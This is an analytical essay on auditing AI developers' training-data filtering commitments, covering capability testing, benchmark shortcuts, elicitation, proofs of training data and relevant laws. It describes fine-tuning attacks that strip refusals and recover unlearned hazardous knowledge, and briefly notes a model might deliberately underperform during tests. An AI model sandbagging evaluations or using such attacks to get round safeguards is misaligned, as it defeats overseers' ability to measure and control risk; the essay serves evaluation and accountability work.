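A company that hosts its model can block some searches, screen the pages the model retrieves, and reserve specialist databases for trusted users. These controls don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model with their own tools.

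### Stages that a commitment must name

A promise to filter pretraining data does not cover most of these routes. A training-stage commitment has to list every stage in the table, or list the ones it excludes, to apply to the system people use.

| Stage | What the commitment must cover |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The training data, software that transcribes or rewrites it, and any components the developer reuses from other models |
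| Mid-training | Specialist data, with a filter at least as strict as the one for pretraining |
| Synthetic text | Which models wrote it, whether they knew the excluded subject, and how the developer filtered their output |
| Distillation | Every teacher, including what it learned after its own pretraining |
| Instruction training | Example questions, answers and conversations |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice tasks, search results and other tool outputs, and the models that judge answers |
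| Customer fine-tuning | Which data customers may use, and whether the promise still applies to the modified model |
| Use | Search tools, databases and documents that users supply |
| Updates | Whether new training data, teachers or tools must meet the same conditions |

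## Testing whether a capability is absent

A single success proves that a model has a capability, but a model that fails may either lack the capability or have refused, misunderstood the question, run out of time or needed a tool that the tester didn't provide. No test can therefore directly confirm that a model never learned something. Testers can only rule out other explanations for the model's failures and estimate how much effort it would take to make it succeed.

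### What 300 failures show

Suppose a tester tries 300 times to get a dangerous answer out of a model and never succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing 300 independent attempts in a row. A tester who sees 300 failures and no successes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. When every attempt fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures.

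A success rate below 1% can still be dangerous. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would pass the 300-attempt test 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Yet someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

One success in many attempts helps an attacker only if they can recognise it. A hacker can run 1,000 attempts automatically and see which one worked. Someone with no training in biology who was given 1,000 sets of instructions, only one of them correct, probably couldn't tell which to follow.

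The limit also holds only for the kind of attempt the tester made. A tester who asks 300 questions in English learns little about what the model would do with a search engine or after fine-tuning. The attempts also may not be independent. If the tester rewords one request 300 times and the model refuses every version for the same reason, the 300 refusals provide little more evidence than one.

### Knowledge tests and their shortcuts

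The easiest way to look for a capability is to have the model answer exam questions from memory. Many of the filtering experiments used WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and consultants worked out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote four-option questions on biology, hacking and chemistry. They tested knowledge that leads up to the dangerous information, is closely related to it or forms one part of it, so that they could publish the test without giving instructions for an attack. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

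The paper reports 4,157 questions. The version described in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) is smaller, with about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on hacking and 408 on chemistry.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into a working plan. If so, a low score is better evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. But a score also depends on how well the model guesses.

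O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, compared with 25% for random guessing. The right answer is probably often the longest because question writers took more care to make it complete. A model that knows no virology could pick up this pattern and appear to know some.

Three other models scored between 50% and 55% when the team showed them only the answer options. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three independent random guessers would do so on about 20. This is why the team used two repaired versions in its filtering experiments:

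- **Robust multiple choice:** they removed those 405 questions, which left 868.
- **Cloze:** because this version never shows the options together, they removed 197 questions that need them, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, which left 1,076.

The repairs lowered scores substantially. The model trained with the weak filter scored 41% on the original test but 34% on the robust version, because it got 57% of the removed questions right. Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained without filtering for this purpose, scored 72% on the original, 65% on the robust version and 46% on the cloze version.

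The first repair may also have removed some good questions. A model that sees only the answer options may pick the odd one out, which requires no knowledge of the subject, or it may infer the question, which can require a lot of knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes these cases by having models guess the missing question. It flags a shortcut only if they choose the right answer but guess the wrong question.

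The hacking part of WMDP may have the same weakness. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined which answers an unlearned model recovered under attack. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which the model improved, compared with 14% of the other 7. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that some of the apparent recovery of knowledge is better guessing.

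Even a test without shortcuts can miss small amounts of knowledge. A model that could answer 26 of the 868 robust questions and guessed the rest would score about 27% on average. Guessing alone gives a score between 22% and 28% about 95% of the time, so the tester couldn't distinguish this model from one that guessed every answer. If those 26 answers were all about one dangerous technique, the overall score wouldn't reveal it. Reporting results by topic and asking about each important fact in several ways can therefore help.

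WMDP is also public, so its questions can end up in training data. A model that has memorised the answers will score well even if it has learned little else, and its score then doesn't measure how well the developer's filter worked.

### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do. The simplest way is to change the prompt. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that adding five example questions or rewording a question in simple ways could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold.

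Removing a model's refusals can also change its score. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored about 0% on written questions about the stages of making a biological threat because it always refused. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further, the model scored above the human experts' level of roughly 20% (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

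Testers can also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a terminal for running programs. This shows more of what the whole system can do, but makes it harder to tell what the model learned in training. To check a promise about training, testers should run the test without tools, then repeat it with tools to see what a user could achieve. Tools don't always help. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to solve hacking puzzles with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%.

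Repeated attempts can matter more. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results on professional-level hacking puzzles and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk being noticed when attacking a live system.

The most expensive kind of elicitation uses experts. For one test, OpenAI had biologists with doctorates write out laboratory procedures that they had used and that weren't online. For each of 52 procedures, the experts wrote three questions in which someone had performed a step wrongly and the model had to work out what had happened. Twelve experts answered one question per procedure as a human comparison. A model can't pass such a test by remembering a web page, and the questions cover practical knowledge that textbooks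 often leave out.

Each of these tests covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. Steph Guerra of RAND says the risk from start to finish is very hard to test, so evaluators rely on "snapshots". Evaluators also can't try every prompt, since there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. A model might also deliberately underperform during testing.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

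A stronger test is to train the model further, as an attacker could. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible, a method Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could modify gpt-oss extensively but couldn't train a similar model from scratch.

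They worked on the larger of the two models, which has about 120 billion parameters, and mainly used reinforcement learning:

- **Removing refusals:** they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability.
- **Biology:** they trained it to use a web browser while answering biology questions, including the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published laboratory procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them.
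- **Hacking:** they trained it on 264 competition puzzles, with a terminal and a browser. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

The team compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold, at which a model would significantly help novices make known biological threats. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse.

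On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four tests run by SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In hacking, it scored below o3, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either area, and OpenAI released it.

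This test was much harder than counting refusals, but outsiders can't tell exactly how hard. O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not report the number of training examples, the batch size or the number of steps. Without these figures, nobody else can repeat the attack or compare it with others.

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were basic, and they didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way. That last difference probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the case for releasing it.

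The most important gap for judging prevention is that the researchers didn't train gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They say that doing so might have improved the model further, and it is an obvious thing for an attacker to try. The experiment therefore supports OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss was below a threshold, but gives little evidence of what the filter kept out.

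Besides filtering hazardous text out of the model's training data, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It hadn't made the same cut for o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities. When the team removed o4-mini's refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology, so the cut seems to have had little effect on what the first model learned. But the models may have differed in other ways, and the comparison doesn't test the filter for hazardous text.

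### What tampering reveals

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with tampering more systematically in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress dual-use biology knowledge in versions of Llama 3 8B. Their 65 models included copies saved at different points in the process and one model from an earlier study. They attacked each model in 11 ways, of which five changed only the prompt and six changed the model's weights or internal activity.

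The table gives scores on the biology part of WMDP for the original model and the best version from four of the methods.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting, or circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
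| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompting alone raised the circuit-breaking model's score by two points, so a tester who used only prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning recovered most of it with no more than 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised the score by more than 25 points. So little training could hardly have taught the model that much biology.

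Tamper Attack Resistance held up best, but the method badly damaged the model. On a conversation test scored from 0 to 1, the damaged model got 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original. A model that can barely write a sentence will pass almost any test for the absence of a capability, so testers also have to check that it still works on other subjects.

Tampering can also help estimate what an unknown jailbreak might achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private attack that most of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A company could therefore fine-tune its own closed model to get a cautious estimate of what users might one day extract with prompts.

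This reasoning works less well for filtered models, because fine-tuning can teach them facts that no prompt could have drawn out. A long fine-tuning attack may therefore overstate the risk from jailbreaks. Che and colleagues also tested only versions of one fairly small model. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of attacks and measurements, which should make results easier to compare across models. It measures both general ability and harmful behaviour after each attack.

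### Distinguishing hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

When a model's score rises after fine-tuning, the training may have uncovered knowledge the model already had or taught it something new. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a way to tell which happened.

They started with a strict definition of absence. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model's weights contain no information about that date, they should not differ predictably from the weights the model would have had if the true date were 1949. In mathematical terms, if Y is the answer and W is the set of weights after unlearning, the information they share must be zero:

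I(W; Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they approximated it with an experiment:

1. They chose facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They applied an unlearning method to all of them.
3. They retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts, or 628 questions.
4. They tested it on the remaining 157, which the retraining had not included.

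Learning the date of one event doesn't teach a model the date of another. If the untrained facts return, the model must have been hiding them. Deeb and Roger measured this with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the untrained facts ÷ original model's accuracy on the same facts

Both models went through the retraining before the test. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method tested.

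This measure makes recovery look slightly more complete than it was, because a model with no relevant knowledge would still get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, for example, the unlearned one would have scored 53%. Subtracting 25 points from each score to account for guessing lowers the recovery rate to about 79%, which is still most of the knowledge.

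They also checked that the retraining wasn't teaching the missing facts. They invented names and birth dates, trained an ordinary model on some of them and tested it on the rest. It scored at most 31.2%, not far above chance.

The same test could be useful for filtered models. If a developer retrained a filtered model on some of the excluded facts and others appeared, the filter probably missed text that contained them. But the others might not appear even if the model had learned them, because each fact might take separate effort to uncover. The test also works only for facts that don't depend on each other. Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as programming is hard to split into independent parts, so their method can't show whether a model has lost it.

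When the researchers taught models the invented birth dates through fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Testers who evaluate a method on recently added facts may therefore overestimate how well it removes what a model learned in pretraining.

### Looking inside the model

Testers can also fit linear probes to a model's internal activity, as researchers did with Evo 2. If a probe predicts the right answer when the model answers badly, the model may be processing the information without expressing it. Probes take little compute, so testers can use them to choose topics for a more intensive attack.

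A failed probe is weak evidence that a capability is absent. Li and colleagues could not recover unlearned knowledge with linear probes and took this as evidence that their unlearning method was robust. Deeb and Roger report that probes also failed on models treated with RMU, even though jailbreaks could still extract the knowledge. A probe can detect only knowledge that is active while the model processes a question, and the weights may hold more.

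A successful probe can also be misleading because much of its score may come from the examples used to fit it, as with Evo 2. Testers should therefore fit the same probe to a model that can't have the knowledge and count only the difference between the two scores.

Better tests of a model's internals may become possible. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on how deep ignorance differs from shallow ignorance inside a model. They published matching filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others could study the difference.

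### Recovery cost as a stand-in for absence

Since nobody can prove that a capability is absent, a developer could instead report its recovery cost, meaning the data, computing and money needed to bring a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one. In practice, testers can measure:

recovery cost = cost of the cheapest attack they tried that closed the gap

Measuring how much training it takes to restore a capability puts hidden and missing knowledge on one scale. A model that is only hiding the capability will need almost none, while a model that lacks it will need an amount that depends on how hard the capability is to teach. The ESM-2 protein models, for example, recovered with less than $80 of computing, while O'Brien and colleagues' language models still hadn't fully caught up after 305 million tokens. If no attack fully restores the capability, testers should report the largest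 attack they tried and how far the model still fell short.

The test result is an upper limit on the resources an attack needs, because somebody else may find an attack that needs fewer. The result will also go out of date as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, so testers should date it. They should also list data, computing and skill separately, because suitable data can be much harder to get than computing.

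Measuring how hard it is to recover a filtered capability also requires two baselines. The first is an unfiltered twin, a model of the same size and design trained for as long on the same data without the filter. Comparing the two models shows what the filter changed, which nobody could tell for Evo 2, and how much capability an attacker would have to recover. The second baseline is the same twin after the fine-tuning that testers give the filtered model, because some training improves a model's skill at taking tests as well as its knowledge.

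The other baseline is a model that definitely starts without the knowledge. Deeb and Roger explain that it is needed because the number of steps a model takes to recover isn't enough to tell whether the training uncovered the knowledge or taught it. The invented scores below show how the baselines help.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 1 million tokens | After 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
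| Unfiltered twin | 60% | 61% | 64% |
| Unlearned model | 26% | 57% | 62% |
| Filtered model | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Model that starts without the knowledge | 25% | 28% | 44% |

The unlearned and filtered models look the same before fine-tuning. But during fine-tuning, the unlearned model relearns the subject far faster than a model learning it for the first time, so it must have kept most of the knowledge. The filtered model learns at almost the same rate as the first-time learner, which suggests that the filter worked.

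Training a third large model for this baseline would be expensive. A cheaper option is to invent facts that resemble the excluded ones, as Deeb and Roger did with birth dates, and compare how fast the filtered model learns each set. The comparison would be imperfect because the real facts fit with the general biology the model already knows, which may make them easier to learn.

The twin is harder to replace. Training it takes as much computing as training the filtered model, so it roughly doubles the cost of pretraining. A developer could train smaller pairs and extrapolate, but Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, so the extrapolation might be wrong. The developer could also use an existing unfiltered model, as OpenAI did with o4-mini, and accept that other differences between the models may affect the result.

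The twin also has the capability the developer is trying to prevent. Someone could steal the twin, and a company that had promised never to train any model with that capability would break its promise by making one. Copies that testers have successfully attacked carry the same risk. A developer can keep these models in a secure environment and delete them after the tests, but then nobody else can repeat the measurements.

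## Writing a commitment that outsiders can check

A developer usually controls both the records of its filtering and its test results. Outsiders can check a training-stage commitment only if it states in advance what evidence the developer will produce, who will examine that evidence, and what result would count as a breach.

### A weak clause and a strong one

This invented clause resembles many existing pledges:

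> We take appropriate steps to remove hazardous biological content from the data we use to pretrain our models.

A developer could keep this promise by deleting a single document. The clause doesn't define "hazardous" or "appropriate", and it leaves out every stage after pretraining. A stronger version might read as follows, again with invented figures:

> (1) We will not train this model, or any later version of it, on the material defined in Annex A, which an independent panel of biosecurity experts maintains. (2) This applies to every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning, to text written by other models, and to the teachers we use for distillation. It does not cover search tools or documents that users supply. (3) Before we filter each stage's data, the auditor will mix 1,000 test documents into it. The filter must miss no more than 38 of them. (4) Before release, the model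 must score no more than 28% on the closed-book test in Annex B, on which guessing scores 25%. After the fine-tuning attack in Annex C, it must still score below an unfiltered model of the same size. (5) The auditor may inspect the data, the training logs and the weights, choose its own samples, and publish its conclusions without our approval. (6) If anyone shows that a released model exceeds these limits, we will tell the public within 14 days and stop offering the model until it passes. We will not publish the weights of any later model until the auditor has approved a corrected filter.

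An outsider could show that a developer had broken this version. The limit is 38 documents because a filter that misses 38 of 1,000 randomly chosen documents has a true miss rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. But if the original data held 400,000 hazardous documents, a 5% miss rate would leave 20,000, nearly as many as the 24,453 papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. The auditor should therefore also estimate how many hazardous documents the original data contained.

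The fourth clause has to name the exact test, because the choice of test can determine whether a model passes. O'Brien and colleagues' weakly filtered model would pass on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, where it scored 26.8%, but fail on the multiple-choice version, where it scored 34.0%. A developer who saw both scores before choosing the test could pick the one its model passed. The commitment has to describe the attack in Annex C just as precisely, including how much data and computing it uses, since the effort needed to recover the capability depends on both.

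The strong clause also makes clear to customers that the promise doesn't cover what the model can do with a search engine.

### What an auditor can inspect

Each kind of evidence has a different weakness, so an auditor needs several.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data records, such as sources, dates and filter versions | Which collections the developer says it used, and how it filtered them | Data that the developer left off the records |
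| Samples of removed text | How much harmless material the filter discarded | Everything the filter kept |
| Samples of kept text | Common kinds of dangerous text that got through | Rare documents |
| Planted test documents | The share of known examples that the filter misses | Kinds of document that nobody thought to plant |
| Training logs and saved copies of the weights | Whether the recorded data plausibly produced the model | Small additions to the data |
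| The model itself | What it can do under the attacks that the auditor tried | What it would do under a better attack |

An auditor who reads a random sample of the kept text will probably miss the hazardous documents that remain. In the earlier example of 400 million documents, a filter that caught 99% of the hazardous ones left 4,000, or about one in every 99,000 documents kept. An auditor who read 1,000 random documents would have a 1% chance of finding one. It would be better to read documents that the classifier scored just below its threshold, or that a keyword search flagged and the classifier then cleared, because these are more likely to be dangerous.

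An auditor can measure the miss rate more directly by planting documents. The auditor writes or collects examples of the excluded material, mixes them into the unfiltered data without telling the developer which they are, and counts how many the filter misses. The auditor also keeps a fingerprint of each example so that the missed ones can be deleted before training starts.

The result depends on how closely the planted documents resemble real data, so they should include translations, badly scanned pages and forum posts. In an experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues found that the classifier that did best on artificial documents did not help when they added it to the filter for real training data.

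### Proving which data trained the model

An audit of a dataset is of little use if the developer trained the model on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) formally defines this problem. It calls the solution a proof of training data, which is a procedure a developer can use to convince an auditor that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

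The auditor could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues proposed a cheaper procedure:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of each document, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character changes. It combines the hashes with a random number to produce a seed, and the seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
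2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the documents that the model had supposedly just learned from.
5. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the auditor repeats it and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

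The seed makes it very hard to invent a false dataset later, because changing one document would change the starting weights and the whole order of training. The memorisation test relies on a simple measure:

memorisation = average loss on documents the model never trained on − loss on this document

A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and then gradually forgets it. The score for a document should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the document or made up the checkpoint. Testing 1% of the documents this way would add about 1.3% to the computing needed for training, not counting any stretches of training the auditor repeats.

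Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and on models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their checks detected invented checkpoints, two training runs spliced together, and data that the developer claimed to have used but had left out.

For a promise about dangerous knowledge, the main concern is data the developer secretly added. The memorisation test can't detect this, because the auditor doesn't have the secret documents. Choi and colleagues divided GPT-2's training into 18 segments and added undisclosed text to one of them. When 5% of the text came from a different source, the weights changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and repeating that segment of training confirmed the discrepancy.

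But a dangerous addition could be smaller than that. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the 550 billion they had trained each model on. If a developer hid that much text in a segment covering one-eighteenth of such a run, it would make up only about 1% of the segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and would almost certainly miss a change of a few documents.

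Repeating randomly chosen segments of the training helps if the secret data is spread widely. If nine of 18 segments contained enough of it to detect, an auditor who repeated two would find at least one of the nine 76% of the time. If only one segment did, the chance would fall to 11%. Repeating two segments would take about a ninth of the compute used for the original training. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance.

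### Cryptographic proofs since 2023

Later researchers have worked on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one such system, ZkAudit. The developer first publishes cryptographic commitments to its dataset and weights, which fix both without disclosing them, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data, such as how many documents contain at least two terms from a list.

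A proof of training would suit a training-stage commitment very well, but nobody can yet produce one for a large language model. According to the survey, researchers are only beginning to define and prototype such proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still calls proving the full training process for these models "prohibitively expensive".

Researchers have therefore tried to prove narrower claims. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning, which takes far less computing than pretraining. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to an approved dataset without checking the whole training process. Liang and colleagues skip the training history and prove how well a finished model predicts texts that meet an auditor's requirements. Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting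 only the operations they measured. Checking it took less than half a second.

With a proof like this, a company could show that its secret model predicts virology papers badly. The proof would not show why, since a model that had learned the material and then had it removed by unlearning might do just as badly. For an open-weight model, the proof adds little because anyone can run the same test.

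A perfect proof of training data would show exactly which documents trained the model, but someone would still have to judge whether any of them taught the excluded subject. An auditor who used a classifier for this could make the same mistakes as the developer's filter. The model might also have inferred some of the excluded facts from harmless ones.

### Trade secrets, copyright and classified facts

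Developers have good reason to keep their training data from auditors, because the choice of data is part of what makes one model better than another. Choi and colleagues' method requires a developer to disclose its data, weights and code, so they suggest running the checks on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The developer would give the auditor only hashes beforehand, and the full data would never leave those computers.

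A complete record of training data also lists what the developer copied. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company in that position may worry that copyright holders could obtain an auditor's files through a court. An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping only hashes, counts and conclusions, but its work would then be harder for others to check.

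With nuclear weapons, the auditor may not be allowed to know what the filter should remove. The US agency that helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier could write the planted documents itself and report only how many the filter missed. It could also publish a hash of its secret list before the audit, so that it could later prove it had not changed the list to suit the result.

### When testing is illegal

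Child sexual abuse material is harder to audit than weapons knowledge because possessing the data or testing the model may be a crime.

Outside checks are still worth having, as the case of LAION-5B shows. This public dataset contained links to more than 5 billion captioned images, and developers used it to train image models including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries suspected of being child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. He mostly compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, so he could search without looking at the pictures. LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it, then published a cleaned version in August 2024.

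The suspected entries made up less than one in a million, so a random sample would almost certainly have missed them. Fingerprints worked because child protection organisations already had lists of known images, but fingerprints can't identify new ones. Thiel could do this work only because LAION had published its dataset. He couldn't have examined a company's private collection in the same way.

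Testing the finished model raises a separate legal problem. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government wrote that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce such images. Developers therefore can't confirm that their safeguards work. Thorn's reports describe a similar problem in the United States.

Britain has begun to change this. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers create a legal defence for people they authorise to test whether a technology could be used to produce abuse images of children, extreme pornography, or intimate images made or shared without consent. An earlier draft would have let ministers authorise tests only to investigate systems built for making abuse images. The final version also covers ordinary commercial models, which are more relevant to a promise about training.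 The government said the authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and then authorise each tester. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and can make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions. The section permits testing but does not require it. The BBC reported that some campaigners thought the government should go further.

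The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI system for producing child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The published text lists this offence as not yet in force. In a factsheet on the Act, the government says the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The offence therefore gives developers little reason to filter their training data.

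### Laws that could give a clause force

Illinois has the most promising American law for this purpose. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, from January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act's framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act includes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

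According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, the framework must cover subjects such as risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity and outside evaluations. The summary does not mention training data, but a developer could list filtering among its mitigations, which would give an auditor a reason to check whether the developer had done it. The auditor would have figures to check if the framework contained the strong clause, but could confirm only that a filter existed if it contained the weak one.

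The law has three limitations for this purpose:

- A developer can change its framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it must publish any important change within 30 days and justify it, so it could drop a filtering clause but not quietly.
- The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a similar form, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Most of the virology a filter removes comes from published papers, so a developer might argue that the Act does not apply to it. A clause about what the model can help someone do would be harder to dismiss than one about particular documents.
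- The penalties are small for a large company. The technology distributor Carahsoft gives them as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. O'Brien and colleagues spent $476,000 on pretraining much smaller models, so paying the fine would probably cost far less than retraining a leading one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, as Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out.

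A filtering clause would also bind a developer that included it in the framework it publishes under California's Senate Bill 53. But when Illinois passed its law, neither California nor New York required independent audits under its frontier AI law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Since January 2026, another California law, Assembly Bill 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified it and why. The summary could reveal that a developer used a filter, but the developer doesn't have to report how much the filter missed.

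The European Commission has stronger powers. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Act also requires more information about data than the Illinois law appears to. Developers must document where their training data came from and how they selected and filtered it, and give this technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Some open-weight models are exempt from the technical documentation requirement, but not those that pose systemic risks.

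Neither the Act nor its Code of Practice requires a developer to leave a particular subject out of its training data. But if a developer told the Commission that it relied on filtering to keep biological risk acceptable, the Commission could ask for the evidence and have experts test the model. The strong clause would give those experts agreed pass marks, which the Act does not supply.

### Who pays for a less capable model

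The developer bears most of the cost of a training-stage commitment, but everyone benefits. Filtering is cheap. The larger costs are training an unfiltered model for comparison, paying for the audit, and possibly losing biologists as customers if the company can't offer them a separate version.

If competitors don't follow, the developer accepts these disadvantages and an attacker uses another company's model. Competitors' releases also weaken any safety rating that compares a model with its rivals, as Reflection's rating of Beam does. OpenAI's policy avoids this problem. In a passage that METR quotes, it measures a model's help with biological threats against the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline that a competitor's release can't raise.

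A developer could make its commitment conditional, for example by promising to filter once its three closest competitors agree to do the same. This keeps them from undercutting it, but the promise has no effect until they agree. An unconditional promise takes effect immediately but may not last, as Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge suggests. One compromise is a fixed term, with a year's public notice before the developer can withdraw. Laws and government contracts could help by applying the same conditions to every developer in a market, although they won't stop an attacker from downloading a model published elsewhere.

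Remedies also depend on who holds the weights. If an auditor finds that a hosted model has the excluded capability, the company can take it offline and train a replacement. Even a Commission order to withdraw an open-weight model would not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

For open-weight models, the audit therefore has to happen before the developer publishes the weights. The developer could offer the model through its own servers for several months, invite outside researchers to attack it, and publish the weights only if the model still passes the audit. It could also deposit money that it would lose if someone later found the capability. The deposit would give the developer a reason to test carefully, but it would not repair the damage.

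Heavy penalties can also discourage a developer from looking for problems after release. A clause should therefore penalise concealment much more than a mistake the developer reports promptly, and it should protect employees and outside researchers who report a mistake before the developer does.
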